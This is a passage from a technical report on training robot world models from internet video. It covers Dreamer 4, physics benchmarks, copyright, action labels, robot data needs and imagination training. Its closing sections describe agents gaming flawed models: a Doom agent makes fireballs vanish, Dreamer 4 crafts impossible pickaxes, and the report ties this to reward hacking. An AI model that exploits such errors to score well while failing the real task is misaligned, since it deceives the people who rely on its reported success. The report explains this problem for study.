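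The player could complete 14 of them in Dreamer 4, compared with 5 in the large version of Oasis, the best earlier model, and none in the small version of Oasis or in another model, Lucid. Oasis could simulate placing a torch or opening a door, but after the player had placed a few blocks of a wall, it filled the scene with large structures that nobody had built. It had apparently learned that walls tend to be followed by buildings, but not that blocks appear only when a player places them. A robot's world model could fail in the same way, for instance by showing a mug in the dishwasher because people in videos usually put it there.

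The developers designed and ran this test themselves, and it included only 16 tasks. Still, the difference between 14 and 5 is large, and the model had to respond to hundreds of actions in a row.

Dreamer 4's memory covers 9.6 seconds, six times as long as that of the best earlier models in the comparison. Anything out of view for longer may come back changed. For example, a robot might imagine opening a kitchen cupboard, spending 15 seconds at the sink and turning back to find different shelves. In the inventory, the small grid of icons that shows what a player carries, items were also sometimes unclear or turned into other items. The paper calls the model "far from a full clone of the game", mainly because of its limited memory and inventory errors.

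The evidence is thinner for real objects. After training on the robot dataset, the model let people steer an imagined robot arm to pick things up, turn over a bowl and move a towel. Hafner and colleagues show these examples on their project page and describe them as a sign of promise for robotics, but the examples don't establish how often the model got the physics right.

### Whether predicting video teaches physics

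Embo expects a model that predicts video to learn how objects behave, but such a model can also predict accurately by learning what usually appears next. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) gives the example of a falling apple. If the text prompt describes the fall, the video can't show whether the model has learned anything about falling.

Saman Motamed and colleagues introduced a test called Physics-IQ in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025). They filmed 66 experiments, such as falling balls and dominoes, twice from each of three angles. A video model receives the beginning of a video and has to generate the next five seconds. Software then compares where, when and how strongly things move in the generated and real videos. Because a real experiment never repeats exactly, a model gets a perfect score if its video differs from the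 real one only as much as the two real takes differ from each other. The researchers found that realistic-looking videos did not necessarily have accurate physics, but they concluded that models may be able to learn some physical principles from observation alone.

*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, June 2026) audited the test, with two of the original authors as advisers. Of the test's 198 videos, 69 had unclear prompts and 59 contained movement unrelated to the experiment. One prompt described a ball rolling towards a rubber duck without saying how fast, so no model could infer what should happen next.

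Better prompts raised the score of OpenAI's Sora 2 from 15.7 to 26.5 out of 100 on the corrected recordings, partly because the model stopped moving the camera. Removing the irrelevant movement lowered every model's score. The corrections changed the ranking of the six models, and the best scored only about 35. A video can still score poorly on the corrected test if it is physically plausible but differs from what happened in the laboratory.

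The audit also found that Sora 2 scored 42.8 on the original test in October 2025 and 12.7 in April 2026. A benchmark result for a model that runs on a company's servers may not apply to the version available a few months later.

*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures relationships within a generated video, so it doesn't need a matching real one. For example, a ball thrown at 45 degrees should rise to a quarter of the horizontal distance it travels, whatever its speed. The benchmark has 40 such tasks. Among eight models, ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 came first with 57.76 out of 100, while Nvidia's Cosmos 3 Super scored 42.46.

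Scores varied greatly between tasks. Every model scored above 93 on showing water in connected containers, which should settle at the same level. The average for an object in free fall was 26.61, although all the videos showed a clear, continuous object. No model scored more than about 26 on a collision between two equal masses. Models seem to do better at showing how things look once they have settled than at getting the motion right, and a robot that loads a dishwasher has to predict both.

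Gao and colleagues tested their measuring software on animations that obeyed the relevant laws, and the animations scored 97.53 on average. When the software ranked pairs of videos, it agreed with a human judge about 52% of the time, but two human judges agreed with each other only about 57% of the time. A model can also score low because it failed to show the requested event at all. The benchmark is therefore better at revealing large weaknesses than at separating models with similar scores.

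Friction matters most for the wet mug. In *PhysResponse*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested it together with gravity and initial speed. They gave ten models a starting image and a prompt stating the physical conditions. For each generated video, they then ran a physics simulator with many different values to find the one that best matched the motion.

The models barely responded to the values in the prompt. They scored between −0.13 and 0.16 on a scale where 1 means that the gravity recovered from the videos rose in step with the gravity in the prompt, and 0 means no relation. Correct simulated videos scored 0.77. When MiniMax-H3, the best model on gravity and friction, was given a prompt for the Moon's gravity of 1.62 metres per second squared, its objects moved as if gravity were 11.8, which is stronger than on Earth.

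In the same paper, repeating the first frame beat every model on standard measures of visual similarity to the correct video. A developer who relied on those measures could choose a model in which nothing moves.

These results don't apply directly to Embo. The benchmarks mostly test general video generators that follow a written prompt, while a robot's world model would receive camera images and motor commands. Some prompts test abilities a robot on Earth never needs, such as responding to the words "Moon gravity", and none measure whether a model can detect from the first signs of movement that a mug is slippery. Dreamer 4's success in Minecraft also shows that a model can learn precise rules from thousands of hours of video of one consistent world, but ceramic mugs are less consistent than Minecraft's blocks because they differ in weight, glaze and wetness.

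It is also unclear whether a bigger model would solve the problem. In *PhysVid* (2026), the 14-billion-parameter version of the video model Wan scored 0.24 on a test of physical common sense, the same as the 1.3-billion-parameter version. A 1.7-billion-parameter model with physics-aware training scored 0.32. But *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) reports that its robot system worked better when it started from a larger pretrained video model. The two findings are compatible if larger models learn more about scenes and movements that a robot can use, while remaining weak on physical laws.

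When Li and colleagues trained a model further on simulated videos with known physical values, its errors fell, even on types of interaction they had left out of the training. This supports Embo's decision to follow internet pretraining with robot data. It also suggests that the model may have to learn some physics from the robot data, as well as how motor commands relate to movement.

The survey *World Models* (2026) concludes that video models capture regularities, such as objects falling, but don't enforce physical laws. It leaves open whether watching video can ever be enough without acting in the world.

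### Choosing the video

"Internet scale" refers to the amount of video, but the selection also matters. VideoGPT overfit when trained on only 13,320 clips, but not when trained on about 103,000 short animations. More video helps most when it shows situations that aren't already in the training data.

In a Dreamer 4 experiment, a model trained only on Minecraft's main world of forests and oceans produced poor video when it started from a picture of the game's underworld of lava and red blocks. Pretraining on internet video could prevent the same failure in unfamiliar kitchens if the video shows enough kitchens.

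Developers also have to choose which videos to exclude. Film cuts make objects disappear, slow motion makes them fall at the wrong speed, and cartoons often ignore physics. A model trained on such clips without labels may learn to treat these effects as normal. But strict filtering removes useful variety, and selecting for success is especially risky. When Hafner and colleagues later taught Dreamer 4 to act, they used extra clips of completed tasks to train the policy but kept them out of the training for video prediction, because they feared the clips would make the model's predictions too optimistic. A model that has seen only successful grips may predict that every grip succeeds, so Embo should include videos of failed ones, such as people dropping mugs.

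First-person video, from a camera on someone's head or chest, shows hands and objects roughly as a humanoid's cameras would. Third-person video is much more common and shows the whole body, but hands are often small or hidden, and the camera may move for reasons unrelated to the task. A sensible mixture might use third-person video for variety and first-person video to show how hands manipulate objects.

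The kitchen version of Dreamer 4 learned from first-person video filmed in 45 kitchens. Its test clips showed different tasks in the same kitchens, so the paper's sample videos can't show how well the model predicts events in a kitchen it has never seen. A test in unfamiliar kitchens would have been more useful for Embo.

### The right to use online video

Embo hasn't said where its video comes from or whether it has paid for any of it. Training on public video usually means copying it, and the copyright generally belongs to whoever made the video.

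In the United States, companies that train on such material without a licence mostly rely on fair use, an exception that depends on the details of each case, including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled on language models trained on books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge held that the training was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. Anthropic later agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge ruled for Meta because the authors had not shown enough harm to their market, but suggested that authors with better evidence might win.

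Neither decision binds other courts. YouTube's terms of service also restrict automated downloading, so a company could face a claim over how it collected videos even if the training were lawful. In August 2024 a YouTube creator sued Nvidia, now one of Embo's investors, over the use of YouTube videos to train AI. The European Union allows companies to copy works for data mining if they have lawful access to them, but rights holders can opt out of commercial use.

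Embo may have a better argument on market harm than companies that sell video generators, because a robot that loads a dishwasher doesn't compete with the people who made the videos. That argument would be weaker if Embo also sold videos generated by its world model. The argument would also do little to excuse any unlawful copying when Embo first collected the videos, and that kind of copying was the expensive part of Anthropic's case.

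## Teaching the model what a robot's actions do

A video of someone lifting a wet mug contains no motor commands. A model trained on such videos can learn what usually happens next, but to be useful for robot practice, Embo's model must also predict what would happen if the robot took a specific action.

Let *o* be the video so far, *o′* the next frame and *a* an action. A model trained on video alone learns

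p(o′ | o) = Σₐ p(a | o) · p(o′ | o, a)

which averages over the actions that people in the videos tend to choose. Suppose nine people in ten lift the mug by its handle and never drop it, while the tenth grips its wet side and drops it half the time. The model will predict that the mug rises 95% of the time. But a policy that tries gripping the wet side needs to know the chance for that grip, which is 50%.

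Action conditioning makes the robot's action an input to the model's prediction. In *1X World Model*, a paper on the humanoid NEO, for example, the model generated four different futures from the same starting image, one for each of four sequences of motor commands. In these futures, NEO grabbed a mug, wiped a worktop, stepped backward and played an imaginary guitar.

### A placeholder for missing actions

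Dreamer 4 can learn from videos with and without recorded actions in the same training run. In Minecraft, each action combines 23 on-or-off keyboard inputs with one of 121 mouse movements. The software converts these into lists of numbers, written E below, and adds another list, e₀, which training adjusts. The dynamics model, which predicts the next compressed frame, receives the sum:

- actions recorded: e₀ + E(keyboard) + E(mouse)
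- actions missing: e₀

On its own, e₀ stands for an unknown action, which is different from the player pressing nothing. When the model receives only e₀, it has to allow for anything the player might do, while a recorded action narrows the possibilities. Videos with and without recorded actions train the same network, so it can learn what a breaking block looks like from unlabelled video and use that knowledge when it receives an action.

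### How many hours of actions Dreamer 4 needed

Hafner and colleagues tested this by training versions of the model on all 2,541 hours of their Minecraft video, but including the player's actions for 0, 10, 100, 1,000 or all of those hours. They gave each version 320 frames (16 seconds) of video it hadn't been trained on, along with the player's actions, and compared its predictions for the next 16 frames (0.8 seconds) with the real video.

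They used two measures of accuracy. The first, peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), depends on the mean squared error (MSE) between the pixels of the two pictures. For pixel values from 0 to 1,

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1 / MSE)

A typical error of 0.1 gives an MSE of 0.01 and a PSNR of 20 decibels. Halving the error adds about 6 decibels. The second measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches, and identical pictures score 1. SSIM penalizes lost edges and textures more than a slight change in brightness across the whole picture.

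The researchers reported how much of the benefit of having every action each version achieved:

(score − score with no actions) / (score with all actions − score with no actions)

With 10 hours of actions, or 0.4% of the video, the model achieved 53% of the possible gain in PSNR and 75% of the gain in SSIM. With 100 hours, or 3.9%, it achieved 85% of the gain in PSNR and 100% of the gain in SSIM. A result of 100% means the model matched the version with every action, though its predictions could still contain errors.

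The researchers took the labelled hours from the beginning of the dataset, which covered fewer players and worlds than a random selection would have. This probably made the test harder, and a company that deliberately varied its recordings might need fewer hours.

However, both measures weight camera movement heavily. Moving the mouse in Minecraft shifts almost the whole picture, so a model can improve its score considerably just by learning how the mouse turns the view. Breaking a block changes far fewer pixels, and the results don't separate these two effects. When a robot holds a wet mug, the difference between a good and a bad grip may also show up in only a few pixels at first.

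### Using the same controls in an unfamiliar world

In another test, Hafner and colleagues trained the model on video from all three of Minecraft's worlds but supplied actions only for the main one, the Overworld. They then tested its response to actions in the Nether, an underworld, and the End, a region of yellow blocks and black towers. The model achieved 76% of the possible gain in PSNR and 80% of the possible gain in SSIM.

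To keep the worlds separate, the researchers sorted five-minute recordings by the items that players handled, and left out two parts of the dataset in which players might have brought blocks back to the Overworld from the Nether or the End. A few Overworld scenes remained in the Nether and End recordings, and these could have raised the scores slightly.

This result is the founders' best published evidence for Embo's plan. If it also holds for robots, Embo could teach its model a robot's controls in a few places and use internet video to teach it what other kitchens look like.

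But Minecraft makes the transfer much easier. The unlabelled videos show a character with the same body, camera and controls as the labelled ones, and lack only the record of key presses. In internet videos, the model would see people with soft hands and different proportions from the robot's. A more relevant experiment would show the model the Nether only in footage from a different game, with different characters and controls.

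Minecraft's controls also never change, whereas the effect of a motor command depends on what the robot is holding, how worn its joints are and what its fingers touch. The same command to close the hand can grip a dry mug but let a wet one slip, and video doesn't record the contact forces that make the difference. A humanoid with two jointed hands can also have dozens of joints moving together, so a hundred hours would cover a much smaller share of its possible movements.

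### Steering an imagined robot arm

Hafner and colleagues' test on robot data was much smaller. It used 180 hours of video of a robot arm, at five frames a second and 256 by 256 pixels. Each action was seven numbers describing the relative movement of the arm's "hand". People also steered the imagined arm to press a ball onto a plate and throw a bowl.

The paper describes the physics as accurate, but neither its main text nor its supplement gives a success rate or an accuracy score for the arm. The recordings included the arm's actions, so the experiment didn't test whether a robot model can learn its controls when only a small share of the recordings is labelled with actions. The experiment also didn't combine robot data with internet video.

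However, the dataset was a good choice for a world model. *Autonomous Improvement of Instruction Following Skills via Foundation Models* (2024), which introduced it, lists 30,582 attempts with 53 sets of objects on five tabletops. About two thirds failed, so a model can learn what an unsuccessful grip looks like.

Hafner and colleagues write that the data includes demonstrations by people steering the robot, but the original paper calls the collection "100% autonomous". At 100 steps each and five frames a second, the attempts add up to about 170 hours, so any demonstrations would make up only a small part of the 180 hours.

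### Estimating the actions in ordinary video

Developers can estimate missing actions instead of leaving them blank. OpenAI's Video PreTraining (VPT) project used about 2,500 hours of contractors' Minecraft play to train a network that infers key presses from video. The network then labelled 270,000 hours of web video. For people in ordinary videos, the closest equivalent to a key press is a change in body position. *EgoExo WM* describes a method that extracts body poses from third-person video and converts the picture to a first-person view. Training on the converted videos improved the world model's predictions and made it more useful for planning.

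A more general approach uses latent actions, which are learned codes for what changes between frames. An encoder E receives two frames and produces a short code z. A second network D receives only the first frame and the code, and has to reconstruct the second frame:

z = E(oₜ, oₜ₊₁), with training to make D(oₜ, z) ≈ oₜ₊₁

The code has to be restricted, or the encoder could put the whole second frame into it. With a suitable limit, the code mostly captures what changed between the two frames.

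*DreamDojo* (2026) trained its model on about 44,000 hours of first-person human video, using these codes as substitute action labels, and then on robot data. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) trained a world model only on natural videos, then trained a small network to translate known actions into the model's codes. The model could then plan robot manipulation and navigation almost as well as models trained on labelled data from those areas. *Latent Action World Models for Control with Unlabeled Trajectories* (2025) reports strong results in simulated control tasks with about a tenth of the labelled samples used by methods that relied on labels alone.

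The weakness of latent actions is that a code can describe a change that no robot could cause. In the study of natural videos, for example, the researchers could transfer the "action" of a person entering the frame from one video to another. *SyncWorld* (2026) raises the related problem that the same code may have different real effects if the camera position or the robot's control system changes.

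Dreamer 4's placeholder avoids wrong guesses about actions but loses the information a good guess would provide. Embo hasn't said which approach it uses.

### Ways to collect robot data

Even a model that learns from unlabelled video needs some recordings that connect its predictions to real commands. Developers can combine several sources:

| Source | What it provides for the mug task | Main weakness |
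| --- | --- | --- |
| Teleoperation (a person steers the robot) | Images and exact commands from successful grips | Takes a lot of labour and records few failures |
| Autonomous play | Images and commands from good and bad grips | Needs supervision, and the robot may repeat simple movements |
| Wearable or handheld devices | Human movements in many real kitchens | Doesn't record how the robot's own motors respond |
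| Inferred or latent actions | Labels for videos that already exist | The labels may be wrong and still need a connection to motor commands |

Teleoperation sometimes requires more people than robots. A San Francisco job advertisement, ResumeGeni's *Robot Teleoperator* (2026), describes two people for each robot, one to steer and one to watch the video feeds and manage scene resets. The employer planned to run six robots per shift. With that staffing, 500 hours of recordings would take 1,000 hours of work, but six robots could produce them in about eleven eight-hour shifts. OpenAI's *Operations Manager, Data Acquisition*, another job advertisement, mentions a "large managed workforce" for collecting robot data.

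Evidence also supports letting robots make their own attempts. *WorldSample* (2026) adapted Nvidia's Cosmos-Predict2.5 video model to a robot. The model predicted held-out robot videos more accurately after training on both demonstrations and the robot's own attempts than after training on demonstrations alone. This makes sense because a policy in training will try many actions that a skilled operator wouldn't.

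People with wearable devices can record in far more places than a small fleet of robots can visit. The robot maker Humanoid asks its data collectors to steer robots and to use the Universal Manipulation Interface, a handheld gripper with a camera. Recordings of human hands still have to be translated into robot actions. According to *Cross-Embodiment Robot Foundation World Models with Latent Actions* (2026), developers commonly give each type of body its own action encoder because a human hand pose and a robot arm's movement are represented by different sets of numbers.

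### How many robot hours a pretrained model needs

Nvidia built DreamZero, the system in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, by training a 14-billion-parameter video model on about 500 hours of robot data. According to *Unifying Embodied Foundation Models via a Model-to-Policy Formulation* (2026), people collected this data by steering an AgiBot G1, a two-armed humanoid. In tests with new tasks and environments, DreamZero made more than twice as much progress on average as leading VLAs. It also learned better from varied recordings than from the same number of hours of repeated tasks.

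The Nvidia team then adapted the model to a different robot with only 30 minutes of undirected play, and it could still attempt tasks it hadn't been specifically trained on. The model had already learned from the 500 hours on the first robot, so this doesn't show that 30 minutes is enough for a model that has only seen internet video. In a separate test, 12 minutes of video of people, or 20 minutes of video of another robot, improved the AgiBot's performance on unseen tasks by more than 42% in relative terms, even though the videos didn't include action data.

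NEO is a closer comparison for Embo because it is a humanoid. 1X (2026) started with a model pretrained on web video, then trained it on 900 hours of first-person human video and 70 hours of robot data. The network that turns generated video into movements learned from 400 hours of robot data, including random play. The 70 hours were almost entirely picking up and placing objects, but NEO also managed some two-handed tasks. 1X attributes this to the similarity between NEO's body and a person's, including how it responds to friction and contact.

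1X ran each task in its main real-world test 30 times. Pouring and drawing remained difficult. Some generated videos showed a successful grip while the real hand stopped short or reached too far. 1X blames this partly on the model's poor depth perception. The human video helped only with unfamiliar tasks. For tasks the robot data already covered, it had little effect or made the generated videos slightly worse.

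But DreamZero and this version of NEO's software use video differently from the way Embo would need to for imagination training. They predict a desirable future and find actions that lead to it:

p(o′, a | o) = p(o′ | o) · p(a | o, o′)

Training a policy in imagination requires a model of p(o′ | o, a), which predicts what the robot will observe after any action the policy tries, including a bad one. A model could be good at finding the movement for a successful grip and still wrongly predict what happens when the fingers close too low. Embo may therefore need more than the 500 hours of data used for DreamZero or the roughly 470 used for NEO.

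Developers of models that predict the results of actions have often used more data. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) describes training on about 1,010 hours from two robot datasets before training for specific tasks. It also reports that Nvidia used 5,360 hours of robotics data and 41,300 hours of first-person movement data to train Cosmos 3 with actions. The developers chose these amounts, and smaller ones might also have worked.

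Better methods could reduce the training required. *Causally Debiased Latent Action Model for Embodied Action-Conditioned World Models* (2026) describes a general video model adapted to robot actions with 1.6 million training samples, compared with 25.6 million for DreamDojo. The two models' predictions were about equally accurate, with a PSNR of 20.4 decibels for the adapted model and 20.0 for DreamDojo, or a typical pixel error of about a tenth of the full range. The sample counts include repeated use of the same recordings, so they show a saving in computation more clearly than a saving in robot hours. The adapted model was larger, with 22 billion parameters to DreamDojo's 14 billion.

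Pretraining on more human video can also reduce the number of robot demonstrations needed for each task. In *Open-HumanWAM* (2026), a model given ten demonstrations per task succeeded 34.5% of the time without pretraining on first-person video, 44.2% with 500 hours of it and 50.1% with 5,000 hours. In unfamiliar scenes, the model with 5,000 hours did better after five demonstrations than the model without pretraining did after 50. But in randomized scenes, the 5,000-hour model succeeded only 8.3% of the time with ten demonstrations.

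Data from the robot itself remains important. *HOST* (2026) describes a robot that can learn a new skill from a single human video, but only after training on many recordings from the same type of robot. Without those recordings, it performed poorly. *Rho* (2026), which covers a VLA, explains what a model has to learn about each new body, including its camera positions, joints and control system. Its developers use several hundred hours of varied recordings for this step, but say this is generally not enough for success rates above 90% on long, precise tasks.

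Several hundred hours therefore seems a reasonable minimum for teaching a video-pretrained model to control one type of humanoid, and handling wet mugs reliably may take much more.

### What Embo has said about its humanoids

Embo has mentioned its humanoid fleet but hasn't said how it collects the robots' data. Even a small fleet of ten robots, working eight hours a day, could record 500 hours in about a week. Getting enough variety in the data would be harder, especially if all the robots worked in one building.

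Embo's announcement also describes a different order of training from the Minecraft experiments, in which Dreamer 4 learned from labelled and unlabelled video together. Embo plans to pretrain on internet video first and add robot data afterwards. If it keeps the two stages strictly separate, the model could lose some of what it learned from the internet as it adapts to a narrower set of robot recordings. Mixing some internet video into the second stage would reduce this risk.

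If Embo later changes its robots or sells its software for other companies' humanoids, the model will have to learn a new set of controls. DreamZero's 30-minute adaptation suggests this could be quick for basic tasks.

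## Training behaviour by trial and error inside the model

Embo has described its last training stage only as practice in "diverse imagined scenarios", so this section again uses Dreamer 4 as an example of how it could work.

### One round of practice

Hafner and colleagues first had to turn a model that predicts video into one that also acts. They added small networks that receive a task, such as mining iron ore, and the world model's internal description of the scene. One of these, the policy, learned by behaviour cloning to copy the recorded players. Another was the reward model. The Minecraft recordings include a log of events such as mining a block, so the researchers could set the reward to 1 when a player completed the task and 0 otherwise.

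The part of the model that predicts video never receives the task. If it did, it could learn that players looking for iron usually find it, and then predict success whatever the policy does.

Practice then goes as follows, with the mug in place of the iron:

1. The software picks a recorded clip as a starting point, such as a robot's hand approaching a wet mug.
2. The policy chooses an action, the world model predicts the next frame, and the two alternate until they have produced a rollout.
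3. The reward model scores each predicted frame, for example giving 1 when the mug reaches the rack.
4. A value function, which is another small network, estimates how much reward is still to come at each frame, including reward after the rollout ends.
5. Training makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than the value function had predicted, and less likely if it led to less.

The next round uses the updated policy. Only the policy and the value function learn during practice, while the rest of the network stays fixed. Training the whole network brought small benefits but took more computation.

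Dreamer 4 starts every rollout from a recorded clip, but a later system could also invent the starting scene. Hafner and colleagues treated 30% of their training videos as separate still images, which taught the model to generate an opening frame from nothing. On the podcast TalkRL, Hafner said that a video model could "dream up a really diverse distribution" of scenarios in which to train robots. Embo's wording suggests that it has the same idea. Invented kitchens would offer more variety than a small fleet of robots could record, but there is less reason to trust the model's predictions as scenes become less like the recordings.

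### From PlaNet to Dreamer 3

PlaNet used its predictions to search for good actions at every step. The first Dreamer replaced the search with a policy trained beforehand inside the model. It worked only on tasks with continuous controls, such as moving a simulated limb.

Dreamer 2, described in Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues' *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), reached human-level scores on a benchmark of 55 Atari games using a single GPU. Its rollouts were 15 steps long, and it could run 2,500 of them at once because it predicted compact descriptions of the game without generating images.

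Dreamer 3 handled more than 150 tasks with the same settings. It was also the first system to find diamonds in Minecraft without human examples, as Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues reported in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025). According to Scientific American's *This AI Speedrunner Taught Itself to Play Minecraft*, it received a reward of 1 for each of 12 milestones on the way to a diamond, such as making a furnace. All ten training runs found diamonds within 100 million game steps, or about 1,400 hours of play, and each run took nine days on one GPU. The researchers made the game somewhat easier by speeding up block breaking and letting the agent craft an item with a single command.

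These earlier Dreamers learned online. They practised in the model, tried the result in the real environment, and used the new recordings to correct the model. DayDreamer did this with physical robots. But a partly trained policy on a humanoid would "just fall and break itself", Hafner told TalkRL, and someone would have to reset the scene after every attempt. Dreamer 4 therefore uses only offline data, a fixed set of recordings. This is safer, but it can't use real attempts to correct the model's mistakes during training.

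Dreamer 4 also needs far more computation for each imagined step. Hafner estimates that its world model is about 40 times slower than Dreamer 3's, though 30 times faster than an ordinary video model of the same type.

### Better or worse than expected

To judge an action, the software calculates a return, which combines the rewards in the rollout with the value function's estimates:

Rₜ = rₜ + γ·cₜ·[(1 − λ)·vₜ₊₁ + λ·Rₜ₊₁]

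Here rₜ is the reward at moment t, and v is the value function's estimate of the reward to come. The factor c is 1 while the task continues and 0 once it has ended. At the last moment of the rollout, R equals v.

The discount γ makes later rewards count for less. Dreamer 4 sets it to 0.997, so at 20 steps a second, a reward about 12 seconds away counts half as much as an immediate one. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the calculation relies on later events in the rollout rather than on the value function's estimate for the next moment. Dreamer 2 sets λ to 0.95, which gives most of the weight to the rollout.

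Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for lifting the mug and another 1 for putting it on the rack. In this rollout, it closes its fingers on the wet side, senses the mug turn, moves its fingers to the handle and lifts. The rollout ends before the robot reaches the rack. To keep the arithmetic simple, let γ be 1 and λ be 0.5.

| Moment | Action | Reward r | Predicted value v | Return R | R − v |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
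| 1 | Grips the wet side | 0 | 1.5 | 1.2 | −0.3 |
| 2 | Moves to the handle and lifts | 1 | 0.6 | 1.8 | +1.2 |
| 3 | Rollout ends | – | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

The calculation runs backwards in time. At moment 2 the return is 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.8, which is 1.2 more than the value function predicted. At moment 1 it is 0 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 1.2, which is 0.3 less than predicted. The difference R − v is called the advantage. It is negative for the wet grip and positive for the recovery, so training will make the wet grip less likely and the recovery more likely.

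With λ at 0.95, the return at moment 1 would be 1.74, and the wet grip would look like a good choice because of the recovery that followed. A single rollout can mislead like this, so training uses many, and in most of the others the mug would presumably fall.

The formula above uses vₜ₊₁, the value of the next moment, where the Dreamer 4 paper and the 2025 Dreamer 3 paper have vₜ. The Dreamer 2 paper also uses the next moment's value, and so does *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), the first version of the Dreamer 3 paper. The next moment's value must be right, and the vₜ in the later formulas is probably a misprint, because vₜ already includes the reward rₜ and the sum would count it twice. In the example, using vₜ would raise the first return to 1.6 and make the bad grip count as a good one.

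### Changing the policy

Many methods change the policy more when the advantage is larger. Dreamer 4 uses only the sign. The software sorts the imagined actions into those that did at least as well as predicted and those that did worse, then trains the policy to reduce this quantity:

loss = 0.5 × (average of ln π over the worse actions) − 0.5 × (average of ln π over the better actions) + 0.3 × D

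Here π is the probability the policy gives to an action, and D measures how far the policy has moved from recorded behaviour. In the mug example, the recovery's advantage is four times the wet grip's, but the two count equally within their groups.

The method comes from *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both* (2024). It trains on examples labelled only as good or bad, and doesn't need matched pairs or equal numbers of each. This helps Dreamer 4 because tasks with large rewards can't outweigh tasks with small ones, a problem Dreamer 3 had to handle by rescaling its returns.

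Ignoring the size of a gain or loss could be a problem for a robot, however. Suppose a quick grip saves a second nine times in ten and breaks the mug the tenth time. Nine of the ten examples favour the quick grip, and the broken mug counts no more than a slight delay would. A company using this method for robots might need a separate safeguard against rare but serious failures.

The distance D compares the current policy π with π₀, a frozen copy of the policy that learned by behaviour cloning:

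D = Σₐ π(a) · ln[π(a) / π₀(a)]

If people in the recordings gripped the handle 90% of the time and the side 10% of the time, a policy that chose each half the time would have a D of 0.51. If they had gripped the side only 0.1% of the time, the same policy would have a D of 2.76. The penalty therefore allows a policy to favour something people occasionally did, but strongly discourages it from adopting something they almost never did.

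### Diamonds from recordings alone

Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4 on their 2,541 hours of recordings, then had it play 1,000 one-hour games of real Minecraft. Each game began in a new random world with an empty inventory. Experienced human players take about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to find a diamond.

| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
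| OpenAI's VPT, without online practice | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Behaviour cloning from scratch | 53.8% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| VLA built on Google's Gemma 3 | 76.7% | 11.2% | 0.0% |
| Behaviour cloning on top of the world model | 89.4% | 16.9% | 0.0% |
| The same, plus imagination training (Dreamer 4) | 90.1% | 29.0% | 0.7% |

Dreamer 4 found diamonds in seven games, too few to measure the rate precisely. It obtained an iron pickaxe, the tool needed to mine a diamond, in many more games, so the pickaxe results are better evidence.

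The last two rows separate the effect of imagination training from the effect of a good starting network. Imagination training raised the success rate for the iron pickaxe from 16.9% to 29.0%. It also raised the rates for the steps just before that, from 51.1% to 58.1% for the furnace and from 27.8% to 39.5% for iron ingots, but made almost no difference to items up to the stone pickaxe. The agent also became faster, reaching the iron pickaxe in an average of 13.3 minutes in successful games, down from 17.0. Many of the recorded players were building houses or exploring, and a policy that copies them will also copy some of this unrelated behaviour.

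The comparison with the VLA is less clear. The VLA had no reinforcement learning, so it is fairer to compare its 11.2% with the 16.9% from cloning alone. The world model still does better, even though Gemma 3 was trained with far more data and computation. But Dreamer 4's world model was trained on Minecraft video, while Gemma's pretraining was general. A robot company that pretrains on internet video may get a smaller advantage over a VLA.

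The researchers also planned the work for the agent, dividing it into 20 tasks and writing a fixed list of 25 instructions, such as mining ten logs, crafting 20 planks and making a crafting table. The agent received the next instruction after completing the previous one the required number of times. A version that learned by cloning on the world model without task instructions made an iron pickaxe in 0.1% of games, compared with 16.9% for the version with instructions. For this item, the instructions made more difference than trial and error inside the model.

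The discount helps explain why, since a single reward for a diamond 24,000 steps away would keep less than 10⁻³⁰ of its value at the start of the game, leaving almost nothing to learn from. A robot clearing a kitchen would face a similar problem. A language model might supply the list of steps, as in some VLAs, but something would also have to judge when each step was complete, because a kitchen has no automatic record of events like the one a game can provide when a log drops. Hafner and colleagues list discovering intermediate goals automatically as future work.

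### How a policy exploits the model's mistakes

Suppose that, in reality, gripping a wet mug by the handle works 95% of the time and pinching its rim works 50%. If the world model predicts 90% for the handle and 95% for the rim, training will teach the robot to pinch the rim. Its success rate in the model will rise from 90% to 95% while its real success rate falls from 95% to 50%.

In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs inside a learned model of the video game Doom. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the model's monsters from firing, and it could even make a fireball disappear as it formed. None of this worked in the real game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) says of this case that "the agent optimizes against the quirks of a neural network".

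Their other paper from that year, *World Models* (which shares its title with the 2026 survey), reports the scores. When the researchers made the model almost deterministic, its monsters never fired. Agents usually got a perfect 2,100 in the model but scored lower in the real game than a random policy, which averaged 210. Adding randomness to the model's predictions made it harder to exploit, but too much made it impossible to learn from.

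Dreamer 4 had the same problem. Hafner told TalkRL that the agent, practising in imagination, tried to craft pickaxes from a kind of rock that doesn't work in the real game. In the model, this worked. No recorded player had tried it, so the training data didn't show that it would fail, and the model extended the pattern from materials that do work. A robot practising in imagination might similarly learn an impossible way to hold a mug, because people in videos rarely demonstrate what doesn't work.

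Errors in the reward model can have the same effect. *WoVR* (2026), which trains VLAs in a world model, describes "hallucinated success", where a rollout shows a task succeeding although the same actions would fail in reality, and the policy is rewarded for them. Hafner and colleagues say on their project page that Dreamer 4's reward model accurately identified success in imagined scenes. But a reward model that correctly recognizes a mug on the rack cannot detect that the mug should have fallen on the way.

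### What theory says about exploitation

These failures resemble reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score from a flawed reward while doing badly at the intended task. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes the connection exact. Let J be the total reward that a policy can expect. A world model is exploitable if there are two policies, A and B, for which

J(A) > J(B) in the model, but J(B) > J(A) in reality.

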